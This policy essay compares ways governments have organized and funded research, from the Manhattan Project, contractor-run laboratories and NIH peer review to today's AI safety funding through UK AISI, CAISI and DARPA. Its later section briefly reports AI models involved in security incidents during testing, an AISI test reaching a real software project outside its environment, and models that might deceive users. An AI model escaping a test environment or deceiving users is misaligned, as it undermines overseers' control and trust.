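In 1942 small groups at several universities were studying how to design the atomic bomb, and secrecy rules made it hard for them to compare results. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist leading this work, argued for a single isolated laboratory where scientists cut off from the outside world could talk freely to one another. Groves agreed, and Los Alamos opened in the mountains of New Mexico in the spring of 1943, with the University of California as its contractor. The Manhattan Project put many of its facilities in remote places for safety as well as security, according to *Reinventing public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001), an economic study of the national laboratories.

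The Manhattan Project also suited a single site because, as Gross and Sampat point out, it had a specific technology to build and one main customer. OSRD's other programs worked on dozens of problems for users across the armed forces. Alignment research looks more like those other programs, because nobody can yet describe the finished product and many companies would have to adopt it.

The uranium program is therefore poor evidence that laboratories work better than contracts. Universities under contract did most of the early science. Government-owned sites took over when the work became too large, dangerous or secret for a campus, and contractors ran those sites too.

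### How the operating contract works

At the start of 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the Army's atomic sites. It kept outside contractors in charge of the laboratories, and its successors, including today's Department of Energy, have done the same. According to Jaffe and Lerner, officials chose this arrangement because they hoped that contractors would protect the laboratories from political pressure and that freedom from civil service rules would help attract and keep talented people.

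The usual agreement is a "management and operations contract". The contractor hires the staff, sets their pay and manages their work, as at the contractor-operated Army laboratory described earlier. The government provides most of the money and pays the contractor a fee to run the laboratory. The National Academies committee that studied the Army Research Laboratory listed three ways to choose the contractor: an open competition, a competition among approved bidders, or no competition.

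A contractor's employees can recommend official government actions, but only a federal official can take them. The committee blamed this two-step process for delays in signing joint research agreements with companies. Similarly, a contractor-operated laboratory that tested AI models could report that a model was dangerous, but only an official could act on the report.

The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, which began as a nuclear reactor testing site, shows how replacing a contractor can change a laboratory. As its operating contract neared its end in 1994, Idaho politicians wanted the laboratory to create new companies to make up for job losses. It had created none in fiscal year 1992 and had earned only $7,000 from licensing its technology. The existing contractor, a group that included the engineering firm EG&G, quickly began signing more agreements with industry,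 but the Energy Department gave the new contract to a group led by a Lockheed subsidiary.

Lockheed gave up several million dollars of its annual management fee in exchange for a share of licensing income. It would keep 20% of the first $1 million, 30% of the next million and 35% of anything above that. It also hired people with business experience to market the laboratory's inventions. Researchers there started five companies in fiscal year 1995, ten in 1996 and seven in 1997. Licensing income reached $343,000 in 1997.

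The bargain was a bad one for Lockheed, whose share of the royalties had come to about $130,000 by the end of fiscal year 1997, a few percent of the fees it had given up. Some of the laboratory's entrepreneurs thought the contract encouraged Lockheed to favor large companies, which could pay more up front than startups. In September 1998 the department decided to put the contract out for bids again. It rated Lockheed's work with industry highly but was unhappy with its record on worker safety and its failure to finish an environmental cleanup at the agreed price.

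An agency can therefore use a contract to redirect a laboratory within a few years while keeping its buildings and much of its staff. But the new contractor will work hardest on whatever the contract rewards, and the agency may later care more about something else. The contractor also has to face a real risk of being replaced. In the late 1990s the University of California still ran Los Alamos and Livermore, as it had from the beginning, and Jaffe and Lerner list neither contract as competitively awarded.

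### The rise of FFRDCs

Many of the Defense Department's federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) own or rent their own buildings, so not every FFRDC is a government-owned laboratory. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995) traces the department's centers to the university research groups of the Second World War. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT led, after a gap, to Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on air defense. The Navy's wartime Operations Research Group became the Center for Naval Analyses. Other centers, such as the RAND Corporation, began after the war.

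Besides their long-term ties to an agency, the centers had unusual access to sensitive government plans and companies' confidential data. In return, they agreed not to make a profit, compete for federal work, serve commercial clients or manufacture products. These limits were meant to keep the centers' advice independent and to reassure companies that the centers would not use their secrets against them.

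For decades each agency set its own terms for FFRDCs. The government adopted a common policy in 1984 and later wrote it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Under the 1990s version of these rules, an agency creating an FFRDC had to show that existing sources could not meet its special research needs as effectively. It also had to publish at least three notices over 90 days, define the center's mission, control its costs and keep enough experts of its own to judge the work. The last requirement matters for alignment research because an agency that relies on a laboratory for all its technical knowledge cannot supervise that laboratory well.

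The Defense Department had more than 70 such centers at one time or another between the start of the war and 1991, with a peak of 43 in 1972. Only ten remained in 1995. Most of the others had lost the special status but continued as ordinary nonprofits or businesses.

### What patents can and cannot show

Jaffe and Lerner provide some of the best statistical evidence on the Energy Department's laboratories, using data on 23 of its FFRDCs from 1977 to 1997. In the 1980s Congress made it easier for laboratories to patent and license inventions and to work with companies. Critics thought these reforms had largely failed.

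The patent data suggest otherwise. At the start of the period, the laboratories produced far fewer patents per research dollar than the average university, but by the end the two were about equal. Jaffe and Lerner also counted how often later patents cited each patent, as a rough measure of its importance. University patents became less important by that measure as their number grew, while the laboratories' patents held steady or improved slightly.

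Laboratories commercialized their work more successfully if they kept a narrow technical focus or a university managed them. Commercialization also sped up more at laboratories that changed contractors. But Jaffe and Lerner found it hard to draw strong conclusions about which kind of management worked best, because there were few laboratories and few changes over time at each one.

The laboratories' record on licensing income was weaker. In 1997 MIT earned $21.2 million from licenses, nearly three times as much as 13 leading Energy Department laboratories combined, though it had spent less than 12% as much on research the year before. Timing may explain part of the gap, since much of a year's income can come from licenses signed a decade or more earlier. The laboratories also faced more obstacles. Livermore, for example, had to ask the department to waive its rights to each invention, whereas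 universities could keep the rights to theirs automatically.

Either measure reflects little of the laboratories' main work, which included designing nuclear weapons and doing basic science. Patents would be an even worse measure for an AI evaluation laboratory, whose most valuable product might be a warning that a company should delay a release.

### Reviews of the in-house laboratories

Reviewers of the military's in-house laboratories have made similar complaints for decades. The Defense Science Board (1962), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, blamed the laboratories' weaknesses on uncompetitive pay, badly designed or misapplied rules, and a shortage of important assignments. It said some federal laboratories were very good despite these problems. It recommended higher salaries, fewer controls and long exchanges of staff with universities and industry, and argued that the country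 needed in-house laboratories as well as universities, companies and nonprofits.

More than 30 years later, the National Academies committee found many of the same problems at the Army Research Laboratory. Managers had little power to hire, fire or reward people, and a delay in buying a simple item could hold up research for months. The laboratory also had too many missions. The committee thought an adequate program in one broad field cost at least $40 million to $50 million a year. The laboratory was trying to cover ten fields with about $200 million, enough for four or five.

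The committee compared four ways to run the laboratory on the same annual budget of $323 million.

| Option | Scientists and engineers | One-time conversion cost |
|---|---|---|
| In-house, with modest reforms | 2,021 | $11 million |
| In-house, with pay and hiring rules like NIST's | 1,779 | $17 million |
| Most research contracted to several centers | 1,604 | $56 million to $70 million |
| One contractor runs everything | 1,357 | $85 million |

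The committee estimated that the same budget would employ a third fewer scientists and engineers under contractor operation, mainly because it assumed average salaries of $70,000 at contractors and $52,700 in government. It expected the better-paid staff to be productive enough to make up for their smaller number, but acknowledged that no proven measure of research productivity could confirm this.

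It urged the Army to adopt any of the three more ambitious options, one of which would have kept most of the work inside the government. Freedom to hire people, pay them well and buy equipment may therefore matter more than who formally employs the staff. A Navy experiment that began in 1980 supports this view. Two research centers in California grouped jobs into broad pay bands and tied raises to performance. The centers and the government's personnel office judged the results favorable, and other military laboratories that later adopted similar rules reported that they could recruit and keep good staff more easily.

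### Proposals to convert them

Many reviewers have recommended handing military laboratories to contractors. Coffey, Lackie and Marshall estimate in *Alternative Governance* (2003) that there had been perhaps 100 major studies of government laboratories since 1962. After a Defense Science Board report praised contractor operation in 1987, the Army, Navy and Air Force each chose candidate laboratories and studied the cost of converting them. The services objected to the expense and the possible effect on staff elsewhere, and the Pentagon dropped the idea. As of 2003, it had never tried such a conversion, even as a pilot.

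The Naval Research Laboratory estimated in the 1990s that converting to contractor operation would cost between $56 million and $146 million. Under the rules of the time, every employee would have received severance pay, including anyone the new contractor rehired. The laboratory also studied becoming a government corporation, with its own board and pay system, whose staff would remain federal employees. It estimated the one-time administrative cost of that change at about $5 million.

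Coffey and his coauthors saw considerable promise in the corporation model, but their evidence warrants some caution. The Navy's research office supported their work, two of the three were on assignment to that office, and the cost estimates came from the laboratory that would have been converted. Nobody had tested the model on a military laboratory.

Contractor operation may also give laboratories less freedom than its supporters expect. A 1995 panel led by Robert Galvin of Motorola concluded that federal controls had turned the Energy Department's contractor-operated system into "a virtual GOGO" (government-owned, government-operated). Around then, the department had one field employee for every 28 people at its laboratories, not counting overseers at headquarters. A government that builds an AI laboratory under contract to escape its own hiring and purchasing rules would have to avoid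 gradually reimposing them.

### Permanence and drift

Some work needs a permanent laboratory. A reactor test site is expensive to build and hard to move, and nuclear weapons designers need classified knowledge that few outsiders are allowed to see. Long-serving staff can remember why an earlier approach failed. Supporters of FFRDCs argue that the centers can keep a specialty alive when short-term contracts would let it lapse. Because the centers sell no products, rival companies can trust them to combine confidential information from each company. An AI evaluation center would need similar trust to compare unreleased models from competing developers.

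Permanence also lets an organization outlive its original purpose. When money for nuclear work declined, the Energy Department's laboratories branched into other fields, and reviewers repeatedly complained of duplication and a lack of focus. Livermore did something similar on a smaller scale in the early 1990s, when it began almost 200 joint projects with companies. Its own officials came to feel that these were distracting staff from the main programs. Congress cut the money in 1995, and the laboratory went back to partnerships that served its mission.

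England (1997), in *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Federally Funded Research*, found a similar problem at the Pentagon's FFRDCs. The Aerospace Corporation, for instance, began in 1960, when there was no commercial space industry to advise the Air Force. That industry was large by the 1990s, but the Pentagon still gave centers work that others could do, without competitive bidding. The task force wanted to open much of that work to competition and close any center that became too small as a result. Its main recommendations covered centers that did studies and systems engineering, and it left the FFRDC laboratories for a later review.

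Senior Pentagon officials who used the centers objected so strongly that the board attached a summary of their comments to the report. They may have objected because the centers were doing valuable work, or because they liked having a trusted supplier they could use without a competition. The task force agreed that the quality of the work was high, but without competing bids, neither side could show whether another organization would have done it better or more cheaply.

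The government sometimes withdraws its support. Six of the 23 Energy Department centers that Jaffe and Lerner studied lost their FFRDC status between 1977 and 1997. But the reasons varied, so these losses do not show that the government reliably drops the weakest centers.

Private companies already have much of the expertise in AI, so a new public laboratory would begin in roughly the position that the Aerospace Corporation had reached by the 1990s. That weakens the case for a permanent public laboratory to do general research on training methods. The case is stronger for work that depends on classified weapons knowledge or on secrets that competing companies would not share with one another.

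## How did peer-reviewed grants become the peacetime norm, and how well do they choose?

Before the Second World War, American medical researchers who wanted outside money usually asked a private foundation. The National Institute of Health (NIH, now the National Institutes of Health) had existed since 1930, but it spent most of its small budget in its own laboratories. CMR, OSRD's medical branch, was the first federal body to pay for outside medical research on a large scale. Peacetime agencies later chose projects much as CMR had.

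CMR built its review system on committees that the National Research Council had set up in 1940 on the medical problems the armed forces expected to face. The committees had no research budget, but CMR did. Laboratories sent proposals to CMR, which passed them to the council. More than thirty committees, which included hundreds of leading medical researchers, then judged the proposals in consultation with Army and Navy medical officers. The council gave each proposal a letter grade, and CMR usually funded what the council recommended. Mandel, whom Gross and Sampat quote, called this use of peer review "unprecedented."

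CMR signed contracts and did not yet run an open grant program. It preferred work on wartime needs to work on fundamental questions, and kept track of which projects deserved priority and which should end. When nobody proposed work on an urgent problem, its members approached the researchers they thought most suitable. This practice is useful because a funder that only waits for applications gets the research applicants want to do, which may leave out something the government badly needs.

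### Bush against Kilgore

In November 1944 Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush how the government should support science once the war ended. Bush answered in July 1945 with *Science, The Endless Frontier*. He argued that new products, weapons and cures depend on basic research, which scientists do to understand nature without a particular use in mind. He thought the government should fund this research because companies would not pay for enough of it. He proposed an agency under a board of about nine people, whom the President would choose for their interest and ability in promoting science. The board would pick the director. The agency would pay universities and other institutions through contracts or grants, leave them in control of their own research, and run no laboratories itself. Bush put the cost at $33.5 million in the first year and $122.5 million by the fifth.

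Bush evidently cared less about the choice between contracts and grants than about who would be in charge.

Senator Harley Kilgore, a Democrat from West Virginia, had been introducing bills to reorganize government research since 1942. He thought the war had concentrated research money and patents in a few large companies and universities. Under his plan, the President would appoint the research agency's director, the government would own the inventions it paid for, and the money would reach more parts of the country. The agency would also support applied research and the social sciences.

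Bush and Kilgore both wanted the government to pay for university science. Bush feared that officials who needed quick results would crowd out basic research, which he thought only scientists could judge. Kilgore thought that whoever spent public money should answer to an elected official. Both concerns had some basis. By Gross and Sampat's count, ten states had received 90% of OSRD's research spending, and a board of eminent scientists might well have continued to concentrate funding this way.

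Congress took five years to settle the matter. In 1947 it passed a bill close to Bush's plan, but President Harry Truman vetoed it because a part-time board of private citizens would have controlled the agency and chosen its director. On May 10, 1950, he signed a law creating the National Science Foundation (NSF), with a director and a 24-member board appointed by the President. Kilgore's side got the kind of director it wanted, but the law did not require public ownership of patents, and in practice NSF largely let scientists judge proposals. Congress gave NSF $3.5 million for its first full year of grants, about a tenth of what Bush had wanted.

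### The agencies that did not wait

By then other agencies were already funding much of the research. Congress created the Office of Naval Research in August 1946. The Navy wanted to keep its wartime ties to scientists, and the office funded much basic research that had no obvious naval use. By the end of the decade it was supporting more than a thousand projects at about 200 universities. It used contracts, but researchers could propose their own problems, and program officers chose among the proposals with advice from outside scientists. Alan Waterman, the office's chief scientist, became NSF's first director.

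NIH inherited CMR's work more directly. As OSRD closed down, the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, took over several dozen unfinished medical contracts and turned them into grants. In 1946 NIH opened a grants office and set up "study sections," panels of outside experts who each judged applications in one field. Its grant spending grew from about $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for nuclear physics both at universities and at the laboratories it had taken over from the Army.

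The delay left the United States with several agencies funding science instead of the single one Bush had imagined. That was probably lucky for researchers, who could take an idea to the Navy if NSF turned it down. The delay also meant that peer-reviewed grants did not prevail over other arrangements. They spread fastest in medicine, where NIH could build on CMR's contracts and committees, while the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission kept buying university research by contract.

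### From call to renewal

A grant begins with a call, in which the agency announces a subject, a budget and a deadline. In August 2026, NSF released 12 calls worth more than $1.5 billion in total. A young researcher takes two to four months to prepare an application, according to the White House report *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026).

NIH then assigns the application to a panel, where at least three members write critiques and score it from 1 (best) to 9. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), the panel normally discusses only the better half of its applications, then every member scores each application discussed, including members who did not write a critique, and NIH averages the scores.

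Some panels are harsher than others, so for many grants NIH also converts the score into a percentile. It ranks the application against those that the same panel considered over three rounds of review:

$$\text{percentile} = \frac{100}{N}\,(k - 0.5)$$

Here *N* is the number of applications and *k* is the application's rank, so better-ranked applications get lower percentiles. An application ranked twelfth out of 120 would get 9.6, which NIH rounds up to 10.

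A payline is a cutoff on that scale. With a payline of 10, an institute would normally fund this application and reject one at 11. Only about half of NIH's institutes, centers and offices used paylines, according to the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2025). NIH (2025) announced a strategy that eliminated them from January 2026. Staff now weigh the reviews along with health priorities, the budget and the institute's other projects. They propose a list of awards, an advisory council conducts a second review, and the institute's director decides.

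The award usually lasts up to five years. To continue, the researcher must compete again for a renewal, with the results of the first grant as part of the case. NIH's standard grant typically pays about $250,000 a year for a project the applicant has specified in advance.

This system is under strain. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications for the January 2027 round, before the small-business deadlines, compared with a previous record of 33,640. To cope, most panels discuss only 30% to 35% of applications. They don't discuss those in the middle third, but these can still be funded.

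In August 2026 NIH also proposed to stop releasing final scores, even to its own program staff, who would see only whether an application fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or the lower half. SEJ's *NIH Plan To Keep Peer-Review Scores For Grants Secret Draws Concern* (2026) notes worries about transparency and political interference. Jon Lorsch, NIH's deputy director for outside research, defends the wider strategy in NIH (2026), arguing that it makes peer review more important. He is right about the written critiques, which staff would have to read more closely, but the panel's ranking would count for less. Officials could pick the weakest application in the top quarter over the strongest, and no one outside the panel's administration could tell.

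### Do better scores predict better research?

NIH justifies the change partly by saying that the scores are imprecise, but the largest study of the question gives peer review some support. Danielle Li and Leila Agha, in *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), compared the scores of more than 130,000 standard NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the publications, citations and patents that the grants produced. Panels might simply reward famous scientists, so Li and Agha tested whether the scores still predicted these results after controlling for the applicant's past publications and grants, institution, career stage and type of degree.

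The scores still predicted results. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. Reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

The study covers only grants that NIH funded, so it cannot show how many good projects the panels rejected. Nobody can observe what the rejected projects would have produced with the same money. Citations are also an imperfect measure, since a mistaken paper can attract many and a useful negative result may attract few.

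Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016), in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Within that group, the scores were poor at distinguishing productive grants from unproductive ones. The two findings are compatible because panels can separate strong applications from mediocre ones, which shows up across a wide range of scores, and still be close to guessing between the 8th percentile and the 14th. When money is short, nearly all the decisions that matter are between applications with such similar scores.

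### Do reviewers agree with one another?

In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues imitated NIH's process to test how much reviewers agree. They recruited 43 experienced reviewers, organized them into four panels, and gave them 25 real cancer research applications. They compared the reviewers' critiques and scores from before the panels met.

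They found essentially no agreement among reviewers. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no closer than two scores for different applications, so an applicant's outcome seemed to depend more on who read the proposal than on its content. Reviewers also disagreed on how to turn a list of strengths and weaknesses into a number, so one who found several flaws might give a better score than one who found few.

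But NIH had eventually funded all 25 of these applications, some only after revision. The experiment shows that reviewers could not agree on how to rank good proposals, but not that they would fail to spot a bad one. They would surely have agreed more if the pile had included some hopeless cases. The experiment also did not measure whether disagreement does any harm. Two reviewers may disagree because each knows a different part of the problem, in which case combining their views is the point of having a panel.

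In an earlier analysis of the same panels, Pier and her colleagues found that discussion, which is meant to combine reviewers' judgments, brought members of the same panel closer to agreement but moved the panels further apart. A confident reviewer can lead one panel to a consensus that another would not share.

Alignment proposals are probably harder to rank than cancer proposals, because researchers disagree about which approaches could work at all. A sensible response is to have reviewers remove the weak proposals and then draw lots among the good ones. According to Kratsios, the United Kingdom's Metascience Unit, which the government set up in 2024 to study how research funding works, has reported on partly random awards of this kind.

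### Longer grants with fewer strings

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso examined whether the kind of grant changes the research. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that picks biomedical scientists and lets them choose their own projects. During the period they studied, an appointment lasted five years, the first review was fairly lenient, and a scientist who failed it got about two more years of declining support. A standard NIH grant paid for a specific project over three to five years, and a researcher who tried something else and failed could find it hard to renew the grant.

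They compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked mostly on NIH money. They looked at each scientist's output before and after the appointment, and gave more weight to comparison scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of the appointees. After appointment, the Hughes scientists published an estimated 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers that ended up among the most-cited 1%. They also had more flops and moved into new topics more often, which is consistent with taking bigger risks.

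This is good evidence that something about the Hughes arrangement worked for these people, but it is hard to say what. The institute gave more money as well as more time, and its name helps to attract students and collaborators. It may also have picked scientists who were about to do great work, and adjusting for past publications cannot rule that out. Everyone in the study was already highly accomplished, so the results are little guide to what would happen if a funder gave seven years of freedom to typical applicants or to newcomers from other fields. A young field such as alignment has to draw on both.

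### The White House report of July 2026

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent *Science: A New Golden Age* to President Trump on July 21, 2026. The report presents itself as a successor to Bush's report. It accepts that peer review can separate good science from bad, but argues that panels struggle to identify exceptional work and tend to fund the proposals their members disagree about least. It adds that officials like panels partly because no individual can be blamed for the result.

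Kratsios would keep peer review and add alternatives to it:

| Proposal | How it works | Main example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Golden ticket | One reviewer can advance a proposal that the panel would reject | A private foundation in Denmark |
| Long grant | The funder backs a person for years and tolerates early failure | Howard Hughes, now roughly $10 million over seven years |
| Fast grant | A short application gets a quick decision | A private American program that decided in 48 hours |
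| Prize | The funder pays only for a result | The Pentagon research agency DARPA's contest for self-driving vehicles |
| Regranting | The funder lets chosen experts give out its money | Intermediaries that already do this for philanthropies |

The report also recommends federal funding for more kinds of organization. Some problems need ten to a hundred people, tens of millions of dollars and about five years, which makes them too big for a professor's laboratory and too small to justify a national one. Kratsios points to NSF's new X-Labs, which are independent teams paid as they reach agreed milestones, and to nonprofit research groups that intend to close when they finish their work. Several kinds of alignment work, such as building shared testing software, are about that size.

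Most of the evidence for these mechanisms is thin. The Danish and American programs are examples, and Kratsios cites the Hughes comparison without mentioning its weaknesses. His best proposal may be a "metascience" unit in each science agency that would run experiments on grantmaking. NIH could, for instance, let randomly chosen panels use golden tickets and then compare what their grants produced with what other panels' grants produced.

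The report's view of who should govern science is closer to Kilgore's than its admiration for Bush suggests. Kratsios argues that elected government should set the priorities and that scientists should be free to decide how to pursue them. Bush also wanted his agency to answer to the President and Congress, but he would have given researchers far more say over what to study.

NSF has already started carrying out parts of the plan. In September 2026 its acting head announced golden tickets, short applications with rapid decisions, more awards of five years or longer, and a trial in which applicants review one another's proposals. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, still calls merit review "the gold standard" and promises to keep funding projects that researchers devise themselves. Stone writes that where NSF chooses the goal, it will "specify the objective, never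 the method," much as OSRD did in its contracts. NSF also plans "Grand Research Challenges." AIP's *The Week of Sept 14, 2026* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* that these could take as much as $1 billion of the research budget and had contributed to a large drop in the number of grants this year.

That trade-off deserves more attention than Kratsios gives it. With a fixed budget, bigger and longer awards mean fewer awards. If reviewers cannot reliably rank good proposals, each mistake costs more money, and there are fewer other projects to make up for it.

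### What critics and supporters said

Critics objected to the report's diagnosis as well as its remedies. Kratsios argues that science has slowed, and cites an eighty-fold fall since 1950 in new drugs per billion dollars of pharmaceutical research. Donovan (2026), in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, calls the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak. The drug figure would be a poor argument against peer-reviewed grants even if it proved a slowdown, because companies do most pharmaceutical research and do not use federal panels to choose their projects.

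Republicans on the House science committee praised the plan when Kratsios testified. Democrats replied that it would move money from basic research to commercial fields such as AI and robotics, after 18 months in which the administration had ended grants and fired scientists. *美呼吁对“僵化”的科学体系进行重大改革* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's coverage, describes policy experts' first reactions as mostly negative. Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, called the report disappointing and expected officials to use it to justify further cuts. Representative April McClain Delaney worried that money for new research organizations might go to those with friends in the administration.

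The Federation of American Scientists responded more warmly in *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* (2026), calling the report a serious and timely contribution. It supported the experiments on grantmaking but doubted that agencies had the staff and authority to run them. It suggested trying new methods first at one designated agency, where a failure would not endanger a core mission. It also found the administration's policy contradictory, because Kratsios was promising lighter restrictions while the proposed federal grant rules would add new ones, for example on paying publication costs. Those rules also conflict with long grants, because they would let an official end an award whenever priorities change, and a scientist is unlikely to take seven years' worth of risks on those terms.

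The National Science Foundation (NSF) awards most of its nearly $9 billion budget as research grants to universities, but it is a difficult place to start. *Congress Should Break Up the National Science Foundation* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes an agency in crisis, with more than a thousand grants terminated or frozen and no Senate-confirmed director.

Faherty (2026) points out in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that there are many plausible reforms, but almost no experiments to choose between them and no accepted measure of research quality. The lack of such a measure would be a serious problem for alignment funders. Citations can show within a few years whether other researchers found a paper useful, but a method for controlling AI systems may gather hundreds of citations and then fail on the next generation of models.

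## How do governments pay for alignment and evaluation work today?

Britain spends about eight times as much on its AI testing institute as the United States spends on its own, although the leading AI companies are American. Both institutes are part of government. The two governments also pay outside researchers through grants, a few ordinary contracts, and arrangements that mix the two. Most of these programs are about three years old or younger, so more is known about their budgets and rules than about their results.

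### Britain's in-house institute

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so the government can give its researchers a new task without signing a contract. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the 2025 spending settlement gave AISI £240 million, out of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan. DSIT (2025) divides this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. AISI had £66 million in 2025/26, so this was a small cut even before inflation. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations.

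That was an odd plan for an institute whose workload grows with each generation of models. A more capable model can do more kinds of harm, so it needs more tests, and long tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power.

In October 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, the government announced more funding in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The package includes another £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that covers the same four years, it raises the total by half, to £360 million. A further £100 million will set up a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will apply AI to biological threats rather than work on making AI reliable.

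UK AISI tests the most powerful models before their release. It reports that it has priority access to top models and has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some of whom do their own alignment research and advise grant holders. AISI also provides Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, so other testers don't have to write their own. In July 2026, one of AISI's tests reached a real software project outside the test environment.

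### The American center

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). That ratio is consistent with the £60 million (about $80 million) in the British plan. If the extra £120 million covers four years, AISI's average budget will be about 12 times CAISSI's.

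CAISI gets access to unreleased models through the voluntary testing agreements described earlier. Companies supply the models, and government staff test them. CAISI does not pay the companies for access. This arrangement costs the government little and has let a small center complete dozens of evaluations, but a company can decline to take part.

The Associated Press compares CAISSI's testing with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. CAISSI runs equivalent tests on AI, but participation is voluntary and it has stopped publishing its reports. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance or announced a role for CAISSI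 in doing so.

### Borrowing experts through TRAINS

CAISI has $10 million a year, which is too little to keep its own staff of nuclear weapons designers, virologists and code breakers. It borrows them through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024 and CAISI chairs.

The founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. NIST reports that people from more than 10 agencies were taking part by May 2026. They cover nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Each member contributes expertise, equipment and other resources, and together they are supposed to develop new tests, assess national security risks and carry out "red-teaming," which means attacking a system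 on purpose to find its weaknesses.

According to NIST, the ten Energy Department laboratories that joined at the start are Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Idaho, Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Contractors run all ten, so the American government's in-house testing of weapons-related abilities relies partly on people who do not work for the government.

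This is a sensible use of old laboratories. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, so it can judge a model's answers about them, just as the Peoria laboratory already had the skills that the penicillin program needed. A new AI laboratory would need years to build the same knowledge.

The drawback is that CAISI depends on what other agencies are willing to lend. A laboratory that needs its best chemist will presumably keep them, and a taskforce chair has little power to object. TRAINS also organizes testing more than it funds it, so its scale is hard to judge from outside.

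### British grants

AISI's largest grant fund, the Alignment Project, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. Some of that money came from outside the British government, since the fund's backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, philanthropies and several AI companies.

UK AISI's official listing for the fund gives two main research questions: how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop a system from carrying out such actions even when it attempts them. Researchers often call work on the second question "AI control." Banks take both approaches with their employees by trying to hire honest people and also requiring two signatures on large payments. UK AISI invites applicants who have never worked on either question, so the fund is partly an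 attempt to bring new people into the field.

Grant holders can also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models, and investment from private backers who want to turn a result into a product. For applied work, the computing could matter as much as the money.

The Alignment Project has closed to applications. According to its website, a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to run other academic grants. Researchers who did well in the first round have no comparable second round to enter yet, whereas a biomedical researcher with a successful NIH grant can at least compete for a renewal.

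AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, described on the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, looks more like a contract. It gives £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits, in Britain or abroad, for work on AI safety and security. An AISI researcher helps shortlisted applicants revise their proposals. Winners sign a grant agreement, attend regular progress meetings, and normally receive their money monthly in arrears after reporting on agreed milestones. The meetings and reports help AISI notice early when a project is going wrong. Payment in arrears means that recipients must pay their staff before the government reimburses them, which a large university can manage more easily than a new nonprofit.

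AISI's first grant program funded 20 projects on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on systems such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. Some of this work could make society more resilient to a badly behaved model. Most of it is probably not alignment research in the strict sense, because it studies these systems more than the model itself.

### The National Science Foundation

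NSF spends over $700 million a year on AI, according to its page *Super Intelligence* (the term a September 2026 presidential order told agencies to use for AI). That is nearly nine times AISI's planned annual budget, but the total covers AI of all kinds, including basic computer science, the use of AI to make discoveries in other sciences, studies of AI's economic effects, and training for workers.

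NSF spends much less on safety than on AI as a whole. In 2023, for example, NSF and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy put $10.9 million into 11 projects through the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. That is less than 2% of what NSF now spends on AI in a year, and the awards were meant to last several years. Other NSF grants surely help alignment too, such as those for mathematical work on how neural networks learn, though the applications may never use the word "alignment".

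Alignment funding therefore totals less than the $700 million but more than the funding for programs with "safety" in their names. Finding the right figure would mean reading the grants one by one.

### Ordinary contracts

Governments can buy some evaluation work through standard contracts. In December 2025 the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, under a program called Artificial Intelligence Quantified. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the job as developing a new evaluation framework and using it to test AI. The program combines theory with experiments to work out when people can rely on an AI system and when they should be cautious.

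DARPA also pays universities for similar work. A $1.8 million award supports researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University who are building benchmarks to measure whether language models stay accurate in new situations and under attack, according to Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. Such accuracy is an important part of reliability, but a model could pass these tests and still deceive its users.

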